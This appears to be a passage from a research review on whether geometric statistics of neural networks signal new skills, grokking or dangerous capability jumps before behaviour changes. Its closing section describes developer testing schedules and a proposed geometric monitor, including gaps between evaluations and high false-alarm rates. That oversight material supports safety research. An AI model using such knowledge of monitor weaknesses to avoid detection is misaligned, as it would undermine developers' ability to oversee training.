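Billa compares measures by their precursor rate, the share of cases in which the measure changes before accuracy does. For hard tasks, RankMe's rate was 100% in the two smallest networks and 75% in the next two. The median lead in the smallest network was about 700 steps, which is seven checkpoints at the spacing used early in training and less than 1% of the run.

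Two measures of the loss surface did much worse. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. This eigenvalue had a precursor rate of 17%. The local learning coefficient, explained below, changed before behaviour in none of the 24 combinations in the smallest network. Billa suggests that a network has to rearrange its representations before the loss surface around it changes.

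The rates come from only four hard tasks per network size, so 75% means three out of four. A measure that led only half the time would still lead on all four tasks one time in 16. The first version gives an overall rate of 25% for the 25-million-parameter network. That would be two of the eight tasks, which contradicts RankMe leading on three of the four hard ones.

### An early collapse comes before every late skill

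RankMe began to collapse within the first 200 steps, in much the same way on all eight tasks. Hard skills appeared thousands of steps later. If the collapse counts as the geometric change, it must come before any skill that takes long enough to learn.

Almost any early event would pass the same test. In every run, the learning rate finished ramping up at step 1,000. According to the second version of the study, no network learned the hardest level of addition, modular arithmetic or multiplication before step 5,700, so the end of the ramp has a precursor rate of 100% on those tasks. The ramp also ended before any network learned the hardest level of sorting, whereas RankMe failed on sorting in three of the five networks.

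Billa's robustness checks support this reading. When the threshold for having learned a task rose from 50% accuracy to 60%, RankMe's rate over all tasks in the smallest network rose from 71% to 100%, even though the geometry had not changed. As Billa acknowledges, each task counts as learned later under a stricter threshold, which leaves more time for RankMe to collapse and recover first.

The experiment also has too few failures to show whether RankMe can predict if a network will learn a skill at all. In the final version, the networks learned 142 of 144 combinations, so always predicting success would be right 99% of the time. One of the two exceptions is a run that Billa stopped early. The other is two-digit multiplication in the smallest network, where the representations collapsed as usual but accuracy never reached 50%. Adding tasks that no network can learn, such as questions with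 random answers, would show how often representations collapse without the network learning the task.

### The lag test

Billa also runs a second test, which does not depend on the initial collapse. It measures the changes in RankMe and accuracy between neighbouring checkpoints, then correlates the two series at offsets of up to 20 checkpoints in either direction. RankMe counts as a precursor if the strongest correlation occurs when its changes come first and that correlation is above 0.3 or below −0.3.

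Using changes instead of levels is a good choice because it removes the shared drift that makes unrelated curves correlate. The threshold of 0.3 is not a serious problem, because two series of pure noise would rarely correlate above it with about 200 checkpoints, and Billa got similar results with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4.

Lagged correlations are hard to interpret here because these series are mostly flat with a few jumps. If RankMe jumps once, at checkpoint 30, and accuracy jumps once, at checkpoint 37, their correlation at a lag of seven checkpoints will be close to 1 even if the jumps are unrelated. The test shows only which jumped first, and RankMe would come first about half the time by chance. The test also ignores the sign of the correlation, so a rise in RankMe before one skill and a fall before another both count as successes.

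The test's window is also too short to include the initial collapse for some skills. Twenty checkpoints cover 2,000 steps early in training, but the smallest network took about 8,000 steps to learn the medium level of each hard task. Any lead the test finds for those skills must therefore come from later changes in RankMe. A lead of 700 steps is more consistent with these later changes than with the collapse, which happened much earlier.

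Billa estimates that the 120 combinations amount to about 40 independent observations, because the three levels of a task are closely related. The true number may be lower, because all eight tasks share one network's weights, starting values and learning rate, and there was only one run per size. A useful control would pair the RankMe of one task with the accuracy of another. If the precursor rate stayed the same, RankMe would be tracking the general course of training rather than the particular skill.

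### Predicting which skill comes next

Billa also tested whether the lowest RankMe value could predict the order in which a network learns its tasks. For each pair of tasks, the value either gives the right order or the wrong one:

| Pairs compared | Right order, first version | Right order, second version |
|---|---|---|
| One easy task and one hard task | 88% | 93% |
| Two hard tasks | 78% | 69% |
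| Two easy tasks | 27% | 52% |
| Pairs whose order reverses between network sizes | 26% | 26% |

The high score in the first row has little practical value because multiplication is obviously harder than copying. The evidence within each group is weak. The 69% for hard tasks comes from 13 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 92%. The result for easy tasks rose from well below chance to chance between versions, so neither figure deserves much weight.

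Reversals are the most demanding test, because knowing which task is generally harder does not help. If one network learns addition before modular arithmetic and another learns it after, the order given by a useful statistic should reverse too. RankMe was right for 9 of 35 such pairs, which is significantly worse than chance if chance is 50%, as Billa assumes. But if an unchanged RankMe order counts as a miss, the low score may only mean that the lowest RankMe values tend to stay in the same order when the order of the skills reverses.

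### Does the collapse have anything to do with the task?

Billa trained a linear probe at each checkpoint to read the correct answer from the final layer's representations. On every task, the probe did better than the network before the skill emerged, so the representations apparently contained information that the network could not yet use.

Much of that information was present before training. On untrained networks, the probe was at least 95% accurate for comparing numbers and at least 87% accurate for parity. A better measure is how much the probe improves between the start of training and the last checkpoint before the skill emerges. For addition and multiplication, it improved by 4 to 21 percentage points. For modular arithmetic, it improved by at most 6 points, and not at all in two of the five networks. Yet modular arithmetic has the most consistent collapse of any hard task, so a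 clear collapse does not require the network to store more information about the answer.

The probe is trained on correct answers, so it is not label-free, but it suggests why internal measurements might give a warning that behaviour cannot.

Billa also looked for a causal link by freezing some layers during the first 1,000 steps. The collapse is strongest in the layers nearest the output. In the smallest network, which has two layers, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, and freezing the input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. These results are consistent with early changes near the output being important.

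The other results are less clear. Freezing the output layer delayed modular arithmetic by only 500 steps, less than freezing the input layer did. With its output layer frozen, the smallest network also learned two-digit multiplication, which it never did in the normal run. A six-layer network learned the hard tasks slightly earlier when either its first or its last layer was frozen. Billa calls the evidence suggestive, and without repeated runs it is hard to separate the effect of freezing from ordinary variation.

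### What changed between versions

Billa has revised the study at least twice, and the final version, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, makes stronger claims than the first.

| | First version | Second version | *The Geometric Anatomy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network sizes | 5 | 5 | 6, up to 151 million parameters |
| Accuracy that counts as learned | 10% for five checkpoints | 50% for three checkpoints | 50% for three checkpoints |
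| RankMe's rate on hard tasks | 100% in the two smallest networks, 75% in the next two | 100% at every size | 100% at every size |
| Hessian's rate | 17% | 17% | 100% for hard tasks in the smallest network |
| Individual tasks on Pythia | No consistent lead | No consistent lead | A lead on one hard task, none on easy ones |

The improvement from 75% to 100% seems to come from reclassifying sorting as easy, which leaves three hard tasks in the second version instead of four. According to a footnote, counting sorting as hard would lower the rate to 75% in the three larger networks. The change is defensible because the networks learn sorting quickly. But it removes the one task on which RankMe failed from the hard group, and the grouping depends on when the networks learned each task, which also determines whether RankMe changes before behaviour does.

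The Hessian measure's score rose from 17% in the early version, which used a single Hessian for the whole training loss, to 100% in the final version, which computes one for each task. Billa still prefers RankMe because the Hessian measure is noisy. But two quite different measures now have perfect scores on the same few tasks, as we would expect if the test were easy.

The largest change concerns Pythia. In the second version, RankMe lagged behind behaviour in the 160-million-parameter model, and gave mixed results with inconsistent signs in the 410-million-parameter model. That version also covers 17 checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, chosen around a known jump in arithmetic at about step 65,000. RankMe on arithmetic prompts declined slowly through the jump, as it did on other prompts.

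The final version uses 72 checkpoints from across that model's training. It reports that RankMe changed about 49,000 steps before the model acquired logical deduction, a task on which its accuracy was only 50% at the end of training. There was no such gap on easier benchmarks.

The 49,000-step gap may not be useful as a warning. The final version's example of a geometric change is RankMe reaching its minimum, which happened within the first 256 steps in the two smaller Pythia models. If the larger model behaved the same way and Billa measured from that point, the gap only means that the model acquired logical deduction at around step 49,000. A developer who saw the minimum near the start of training would have had no reason to expect the skill at that step rather than at step 20,000 or not at all.

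The point at which a model acquires a skill is also uncertain. For Pythia, Billa dates acquisition by the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Elsewhere in the paper, Billa rejects this method because, on the algorithmic tasks, that probability passed its midpoint when accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%. The paper also lists only 26 logical-reasoning prompts for Pythia, so a single answer changes accuracy on that set by almost four percentage points.

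The explanation changed along with the result. The second version attributes the failure on Pythia to training text without clear boundaries between tasks, while the final version attributes it to benchmarks that were too easy for the model. The smaller Pythia models offer a direct test of the new explanation, because more of the benchmarks should be hard for them.

### The local learning coefficient

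Nearly every network has some weights, or combinations of weights, that can change without affecting the loss. Mathematicians call a point on the loss surface degenerate when such changes are possible there. The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate the surface is around the current weights, and a lower value means more degeneracy.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define it by volume. Take all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

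V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula has an additional logarithmic factor.)

With a single weight *w* and a minimum at zero, there are three simple cases:

- If the loss is w², it stays within ε for *w* between −√ε and √ε. The width of that range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, the valley has a flatter bottom. The width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.
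- If the loss does not depend on *w*, the width stays the same and λ is 0.

For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with *d* weights, λ is d/2, and each weight that has no effect lowers it by 1/2. The coefficient therefore resembles a count of the weights in use. The second derivative at the minimum is zero in both the second and third cases, so the Hessian cannot be used to tell them apart.

Nobody can compute the volume for a real network, so researchers estimate λ with a random walk. The walk starts at the current weights w\*, moves mostly towards lower loss with some random noise, and has a penalty for straying too far. The estimate is

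λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at w\*)

where *n* is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. On a highly degenerate surface, the walk easily finds other places with low loss, so the estimate is small.

The theory applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still use the formula, and report stable estimates as long as the penalty is strong enough. For a language model, the estimate needs no more labels than the loss does.

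### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. They smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus, where it briefly stops rising or falling. The plateaus divide training into five stages:

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
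| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow each token |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | To look back at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | To continue patterns from earlier in the text |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant that they could identify |

During the third and fourth stages, the model forms one mechanism from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier tokens it draws on. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again, one head records which token came before each token. A second, called an induction head, uses those records to find what followed the earlier "Ms" and predict "Okafor". Separate training runs went through similar stages.

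The coefficient can change substantially while the loss barely changes. In a second experiment, a model of 50,000 parameters learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. In two late stages of training, its loss fell by only 0.07 and 0.05, while the coefficient fell by 12.3 and 44.1. Over the same period, the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs while continuing to improve on typical ones.

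The coefficient changes at the same time as behaviour rather than before it, which limits its use as a warning. Billa found the same weakness. A plateau is also easiest to recognise after the curve has started moving again, when the next stage has already begun. Hoogland and colleagues leave open whether degeneracy causes the changes in behaviour.

Other geometric changes coincide with new behaviour. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict where lines of text break. As its predictions became accurate, an ordered, one-dimensional structure for counting characters formed in its representations. Hoogland and colleagues cite 2024 work by Chen and colleagues in which the intrinsic dimension of a language model's embeddings spiked when attention patterns that follow grammar appeared.

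Hoogland and colleagues found one precursor to induction heads. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism began to write to and read from the same directions. This happened before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in what the heads attended to, and at least 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed. But they knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished model. Using this signal as a warning would require knowing in advance what mechanism a skill depends on.

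### Skills that appear by chance

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the point in training at which a skill appears can depend on the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. The studies above all treat this timing as if it were fixed by the model and its training data.

The experiments used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. A skill counted as present if the model's most likely next token was correct. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned the repetition task, and the others learned it at widely different training steps. All ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

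The results were similar for pattern completion and for working out which person a sentence refers to. Baherwani and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2026) had already found that on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail completely depending on the random seed.

In individual runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns but already had nearly everything else the skill required.

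They saw the same thing in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, where each output depended on three of 16 input bits. The model learned the outputs one at a time, in sudden steps, and in an order that varied between seeds. In one step, the attention of two heads narrowed onto the relevant bits as the loss fell. This narrowing can be measured without labels, but here it happened together with the change in performance. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the correct bits from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

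Billa's versions may contain some of the same variation. The 1.8-million-parameter network reaches the same threshold for two-digit addition at step 6,000 in one version and at step 3,100 in the next. If these are separate training runs, the timing varied between them by about four times the 700-step median lead reported for the smallest network.

When learning a skill depends on the random seed, features that all runs share, such as model size, training data or the usual shape of the RankMe curve, cannot predict which runs will acquire it. If six runs in ten acquire the skill, these features can support only a 60% forecast for each run. This limit probably matters most for skills that a model can only just learn, because larger models acquired the repetition task every time.

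A geometric statistic could do better only if it differed between seeds before the skill appeared. That is possible if the starting weights largely decide the outcome. If the outcome depends on chance events later in training, no measurement taken before those events could predict it. Computing RankMe and intrinsic dimension on the ten-seed Pythia runs would help to separate these cases. Because some seeds never learn the skill, it would also show how often the geometry changes without the skill following, which could hardly be tested on Billa's networks.

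## Detecting grokking from geometry

In small networks that generalise long after fitting their training data, some internal measures change before or during the transition to generalisation, while the training loss shows almost no sign of it. The reported lead times depend heavily on how researchers date the transition, and few studies count false alarms. None of the studies below tested its detector during language-model pretraining.

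### Why modular addition is a convenient test

Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022, in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 is 3. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network trains repeatedly on a fraction of them.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1,881 of these sums. It answered all of them correctly within about 500 steps. Its accuracy on the other sums stayed near chance (1%) for thousands of steps, then jumped, reaching 99% at step 14,360 on average. By that point such a network has learned a general method for adding. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed one and found that it represents numbers with sines and cosines, like positions on a circle, and adds them using trigonometric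 identities.

After step 500 the training loss provides almost no new information, but an internal measure still could. One run takes about five minutes on a single graphics card, so researchers can repeat the experiment with many random seeds. They also know the answer to every sum, so they can see exactly when the network generalises.

Anyone who has the answers to a few hundred unseen sums can detect grokking by testing the network on them. A geometric detector is only useful if it detects grokking earlier than that test or works without answers.

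### Mean local dimension

*Less is More* (2025) applies the TwoNN estimator to small neighbourhoods of token vectors from the last layer and averages the results. It uses the training sums as inputs and does not need their answers.

The networks were trained on addition modulo 197, using 10% to 50% of the possible sums, with five seeds per setting. The mean local dimension rose over the first few thousand steps. In the networks that grokked, it then dropped as validation accuracy (accuracy on unseen sums) began to rise. The paper describes the dimension as anticipating grokking, but its lead over the first visible improvement was about zero.

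Networks trained on only 10% or 15% of the sums did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and their local dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat. None of these settings produced a misleading drop, but the paper does not define how large a drop must be to signal grokking, so it has no false-alarm rate. Because these networks also had less training data than the others, a harder test would use networks trained on the same data, only some of which grok.

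### Local dimension in fine-tuning

*Less is More* also tracks local dimension during the fine-tuning of larger models. Fine-tuning RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on a set of dialogues lowered the local dimension on unseen dialogues from the same set by 1.19 standard deviations. On Wikipedia and Reddit comments, it shifted by only about 0.1. The change therefore appears mainly on text similar to the fine-tuning data, and measuring local dimension only on general-purpose text could miss it.

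In a second experiment, a model learned to track what a user wants during a conversation. Its validation loss reached a minimum after 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop training. But accuracy kept improving, and local dimension kept falling, until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches. Local dimension, measured from the training inputs alone, was a better guide to when to stop than validation loss.

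The third experiment was on recognising emotions in dialogue. Local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8. Validation loss also rose strongly after the first pass, which suggests overfitting. But the score that counts every emotion equally kept improving for about two more passes, while the score weighted towards common emotions fell. The model was trading performance on common emotions for performance on rare ones as the dimension rose, so a developer who stopped training at the lowest dimension would have missed the gains on rare emotions.

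As with other estimates of intrinsic dimension, the values are only relative, and *Less is More* advises against comparing them between architectures.

### A fall in spectral entropy

Truong and colleagues use spectral entropy, which is the logarithm of the eigenvalue version of effective rank, and divide it by the logarithm of the network's width so that it ranges from 0 to 1. They compute it without labels, from the vectors just before the output layer on 512 training inputs. In their 128-wide network, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.609 by the time of grokking, which corresponds to the effective rank falling from about 44 to 19.

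The alarm goes off when the entropy drops by more than 0.05 within five measurements. On modular addition, it went off before grokking in all ten seeds, by 1,020 steps on average. On a second task, combining permutations of five objects, it went off before grokking in only five of ten seeds. On this task, the networks grokked much sooner, after 4,380 steps on average, which left less time for the alarm to go off.

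Spectral entropy can also fall without the network generalising. A feed-forward network without attention learned the training sums for addition modulo 41, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but it had not generalised after 80,000 steps. Its vectors had concentrated onto directions almost unrelated to the sines and cosines used in the correct method. Spectral entropy cannot distinguish this from useful compression, and checking the directions requires knowing the solution in advance.

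Truong and colleagues also propose 0.609 as a critical threshold that the entropy crosses before every transition. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so they could calculate it only afterwards. In a five-seed replication, three networks grokked while their entropy was still above this threshold, at 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654.

A formula that forecasts grokking from the gap between the current entropy and this threshold has the same weakness. Its reported average error of 4.1% is for forecasts made just before grokking, when a forecast is of little use. The 95% interval for an individual run is about 6,000 steps either way, in runs that took 14,360 steps on average.

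To test whether falling entropy causes generalisation, the researchers blended 10% of another example's vector into each vector during training. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. However, blending unrelated vectors multiplies the variance in every direction by about the same factor (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so it does not directly change the entropy. The delay may instead come from training on noisier vectors.

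### Detectors that need labels

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, groups the vectors of unseen sums by their correct answer. The detector is a ratio:

ILDR = average squared distance between group centres / average squared distance of vectors from their own centre

The ratio rises as the representations of sums with the same answer move closer together and those with different answers move apart. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. On modular multiplication, the alarm went off an average of 950 steps before the network reached 95% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 250 steps over eight seeds.

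The lead varied with the amount of training data, from 3,400 steps when the network trained on 20% of the examples to 500 steps with 30%. With 40% the alarm came 500 steps late, and with 50% the lead was zero. The fixed baseline explains part of the failure. The 40% and 50% networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so Golwala took the baseline when they had already generalised or were about to.

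This detector requires labelled, unseen examples, which could be used to measure accuracy directly. In five further runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%, and was above 30% in four of them. Chance is about 1%, so a rise in accuracy may have been detectable at nearly the same time as the alarm. Golwala reports no false-alarm rate.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) presents a method that records the log-probability of the correct answer on 100 training examples. The method therefore needs training labels, and it uses the model's outputs rather than its hidden states. It summarises the log-probabilities by 19 percentiles, fits a linear rule for how the percentiles change over a short stretch of training, and measures how badly the rule fits. A poor fit suggests that the outputs are reorganising.

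They tested several alarm rules on new seeds, with 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

| Misfit needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two successive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times the baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The middle rule, which the researchers fixed in advance, raised ten alarms, six of them false. The 95% interval for its median lead runs from 142 to 2,426 steps. On a different set of seeds, it detected none of the grokking runs. A version that used hidden states raised no alarm in any of four grokking runs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the method being designed for single numbers rather than vectors.

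### A signal from the loss surface

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reads the weights and gradients instead of the representations. The measure, called the commutator defect, tests whether the order of two training updates matters:

1. From the current weights, take one step on batch A and then one on batch B.
2. Return to the starting weights and take the two steps in the opposite order.
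3. Measure the distance between the two end points, relative to the sizes of the steps.

The measure is zero on an evenly sloping loss surface, where the order of the steps makes no difference, and grows as the surface becomes more curved. Computing it requires the training labels because the steps use the training loss. The alarm goes off when the measure exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

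Xu tested it on SCAN, which involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on a task that requires tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Whenever a run had both an alarm and a transition, the alarm came first. One SCAN run grokked without an alarm.

False alarms are a bigger concern. In an earlier study of modular arithmetic (Xu, 2026, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*), curvature began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation, but it also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never generalised, well past the tenfold mark. The later paper reports no false positives, but it counts a control run as a false positive only if the run grokked, even though a false alarm is a run that sets off the alarm without grokking.

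Xu also finds that lead time grows with the time a network takes to grok. This is partly true by definition, since lead time is the grokking step minus the alarm step. On the bracket task at one learning rate, the alarm came at step 200 in all three seeds, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the alarm's timing did not indicate which network would grok first.

### How the choice of date inflates lead times

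Researchers date grokking by different accuracy thresholds and, as in Billa's study, a stricter one lengthens the lead. Xu's paper uses two definitions in different sections. With the same seeds, learning rates and alarm steps, they give very different leads:

| Run | Lead before first reaching 95% | Lead before staying above 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, seed 42 | 400 steps | 2,700 steps |
| Brackets, seed 137 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
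| Brackets, seed 2024 | 800 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, seed 42 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, seed 137 | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

"Staying above" means three measurements in a row. This rule is reasonable when accuracy is unstable, but it can hide how early the ability appeared. In one bracket run with a high learning rate, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but did not stay there for three measurements until step 11,900. The alarm's lead is therefore either zero or 11,000 steps, depending on whether the rule is applied.

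Someone worried about a dangerous ability would want to know when it first appears, even if the model cannot yet use it reliably. The most relevant lead time is therefore the time between the alarm and the first clear rise in performance above chance, which most of these studies do not report.

### The measurement audit

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, July 2026) audits how researchers measure grokking. Truong was also first author on the spectral-entropy study. The audit tracks the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for each number, in networks that learned addition or multiplication modulo 59. The networks trained for 200,000 steps, far beyond grokking.

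In feed-forward networks, the rank kept falling long after the network had generalised. It settled near its final value about 18,000 steps later for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, roughly as many steps as the networks had taken to grok. The rank at the transition was three to five times its final value in these networks, and 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value in transformers trained until the rank had settled.

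Measuring effective rank only at the grokking transition can also miss differences between networks that appear later. Truong fixed the overall size of the weights at several levels. At two neighbouring levels, the effective ranks were about 46 and 48 at grokking, but 42 and 12 after long training. The first network had reached only about 99% accuracy and never compressed.

With layer normalisation, which rescales each vector inside the network, more of the fall in rank came after grokking. In a transformer without it, 87% of the total fall had happened by the time of grokking. Adding layer normalisation alone reduced that share to 25%. The comparison used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

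Truong suspected that normalisation delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. A control that rescaled only the embeddings did not reproduce the delay, so Truong rejected this explanation, using criteria set before the run.

Even the final rank can be misleading if training stops too early. In some feed-forward runs, the rank settled at about 22 after grokking, then collapsed to about 4 much later.

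### Weights and activations

The audit's main result concerns the embedding matrix, which consists of weights, so it may not apply to statistics computed from hidden states. Some evidence suggests that it does. Truong also measured the transformers' activations and found that readings at grokking were too high there as well. The audit cites work by Brown and colleagues in which the intrinsic dimension of last-layer activations rose at the start of generalisation, then fell below its earlier level.

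Dimension moved in the opposite direction in *Less is More*, where it was already dropping as generalisation began. Both studies estimate the intrinsic dimension of last-layer activations on modular arithmetic, but their tasks and estimation methods differ, and nobody has yet compared the two measures on the same runs.

In the spectral-entropy study, entropy fell by another 0.039 on average after grokking, equivalent to a drop in effective rank from about 19 to 16. But each run had only about 12 measurements after the transition, covering at most 2,400 steps. The entropy was still falling when the measurements ended, so its final value could be much lower.

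### Why a measure can lead, coincide or lag

The audit also cites studies of other measures. Sivasankar tracked how well a network's sine and cosine components work together, and Tang and colleagues looked for loops in the arrangement of embedding vectors. The table shows when each measure changed relative to grokking, as each study dated it:

| Measure | Read from | Labels | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
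| Coordination of sines and cosines (Sivasankar) | Internal structure of the solution | Requires knowing the solution | 500 to 3,000 steps before |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | Activations | None | About 1,000 before, on addition |
| ILDR (Golwala) | Activations | Answers to unseen sums | 3,400 before to 500 after, depending on the amount of data |
| Mean local dimension (*Less is More*) | Activations | None | About the same time |
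| Total size of the weights (Golwala) | Weights | None | About 450 after |
| Loops among embeddings (Tang and colleagues) | Weights | None | About 1,000 after |
| Effective rank of embeddings (Truong) | Weights | None | 17,000 to 18,000 after |

The dates refer to different kinds of event. The entropy alarm marks a sharp fall, while the audit marks when the fall is nearly complete. A curve that starts falling before grokking and finishes afterwards could count as leading or lagging, depending on which point a researcher picks. In the transformer without layer normalisation, for example, most of the compression came before grokking, but the rank took thousands more steps to settle.

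The geometric signal also depends on which part of the network is measured. According to the audit, AlQuabeh and colleagues found that the rank of the embeddings stayed largely stable while the next layer compressed. Whether the geometry changes before or after grokking can also depend on the task. Xu measured how closely the weight changes followed a single direction. This concentration began to fall before grokking on the bracket task, but on SCAN it was still rising when the network grokked.

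*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) reports an "effective dimensionality" that crosses 1 at the transition. Despite its name, this quantity describes how cascades of gradient changes grow with the size of the network, not how many directions the representations use. The main experiment also uses the same four examples for training and testing, so it cannot show delayed generalisation.

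### From repeated sums to fresh text

In Truong and colleagues' main experiment, the network trained on each sum about 3,900 times before it grokked. Language models train on much of their pretraining text only once or a few times. When the text is new, the training loss measures performance on unseen data, so it would not stay flat while the model learned to generalise. A geometric detector would then lose most of the main advantage it has in these experiments.

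Something similar to grokking could still happen to part of what a model learns. Some passages and facts recur many times in the training text, and a model could memorise them long before it learns the rule behind them. Because they make up a small share of the text, the overall loss might barely change when the model learns the rule. The loss on a separate set of relevant examples would be the natural comparison.

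A detector would also have to pick out one skill among many. The small networks used all their capacity for one task, so learning it reorganised most of their representations. A language model learns thousands of things at once, and the statistic may hardly change when the model learns one of them. Billa's measurements on Pythia are not encouraging, since RankMe on arithmetic prompts declined slowly through a known jump in arithmetic ability.

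The training conditions differ as well. Most of these experiments sped up grokking with a weight decay of 1.0, at least twice the highest value in Kulkarni and colleagues' language models. Transformer language models also normally include normalisation layers. If the audit's result carried over to them, much of the compression would come after the ability had appeared.

Fine-tuning is closer to the original setting, because developers often repeat a small dataset several times. *Less is More* suggests that local dimension can be useful there, though its results come from older, smaller models and a few tasks. For pretraining, researchers could test the detectors directly by mixing a small, repeated set of modular sums into a large body of fresh text. They could then check whether any detector signals before accuracy on unseen sums begins to rise, and how often it signals when the model never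 learns the rule.

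## Watching a training run for dangerous capability jumps

A geometric monitor could run between the dangerous-capability tests that developers already use. But at plausible error rates, most of its alarms would be false, and an alarm would not show which ability had changed. Small evaluations with answer keys are a better first choice because they measure the ability directly and can take less computation.

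### What developers test during training

Companies that train the largest models publish safety frameworks. The frameworks list the dangerous abilities the companies test for, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the precautions each ability would require.

Early frameworks tied testing to effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for an evaluation at every doubling during a training run. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for one at every sixfold increase. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, automated tests come first, and a score above a set threshold leads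 to a more thorough investigation. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may set different triggers.

Tests tied to compute leave long gaps. If a run saves 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints and the developer tests at every doubling of compute, the last three tests fall at checkpoints 250, 500 and 1,000. The developer then runs no tests during the second half of the run, when the model is most capable, until training ends.

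The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose the greatest risks, it requires a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations at "trigger points" along the way. Developers choose these points, for example by time, training compute or stage of development, and must justify their choice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and also lets them set the testing schedule.

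Between tests, evaluators rely on trends. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. METR based that judgment on an aggressive six-month extrapolation of the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It could not rule out a break in the trend, for example after an algorithmic breakthrough.

None of these documents requires a geometric statistic, and no developer appears to have reported effective rank or intrinsic dimension as safety evidence in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. But the EU code leaves the choice of trigger points open, so a developer could in principle use a geometric alarm as one.

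### How a geometric monitor would work

A monitor for dangerous virology, for example, could have five parts:

1. Prompts. The developer collects several thousand passages on hazardous virology, with no answers, and a control set of harmless biology passages of the same length.
2. Readings. At every checkpoint, the monitor computes the effective rank of the last-token vectors for each set and subtracts the control value from the hazardous one. Changes that affect all biology text equally then cancel out.
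3. Baseline. The developer computes the same difference at matching points in earlier runs, and expresses each new reading as z, the number of standard deviations above or below their average.
4. Change-point test. A statistical rule decides whether the readings have moved away from the baseline.
5. Response. An alarm triggers a fuller evaluation of that checkpoint, with answer keys and testers who are skilled at drawing out a model's abilities.

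One standard change-point test keeps a running total of unusually high readings:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

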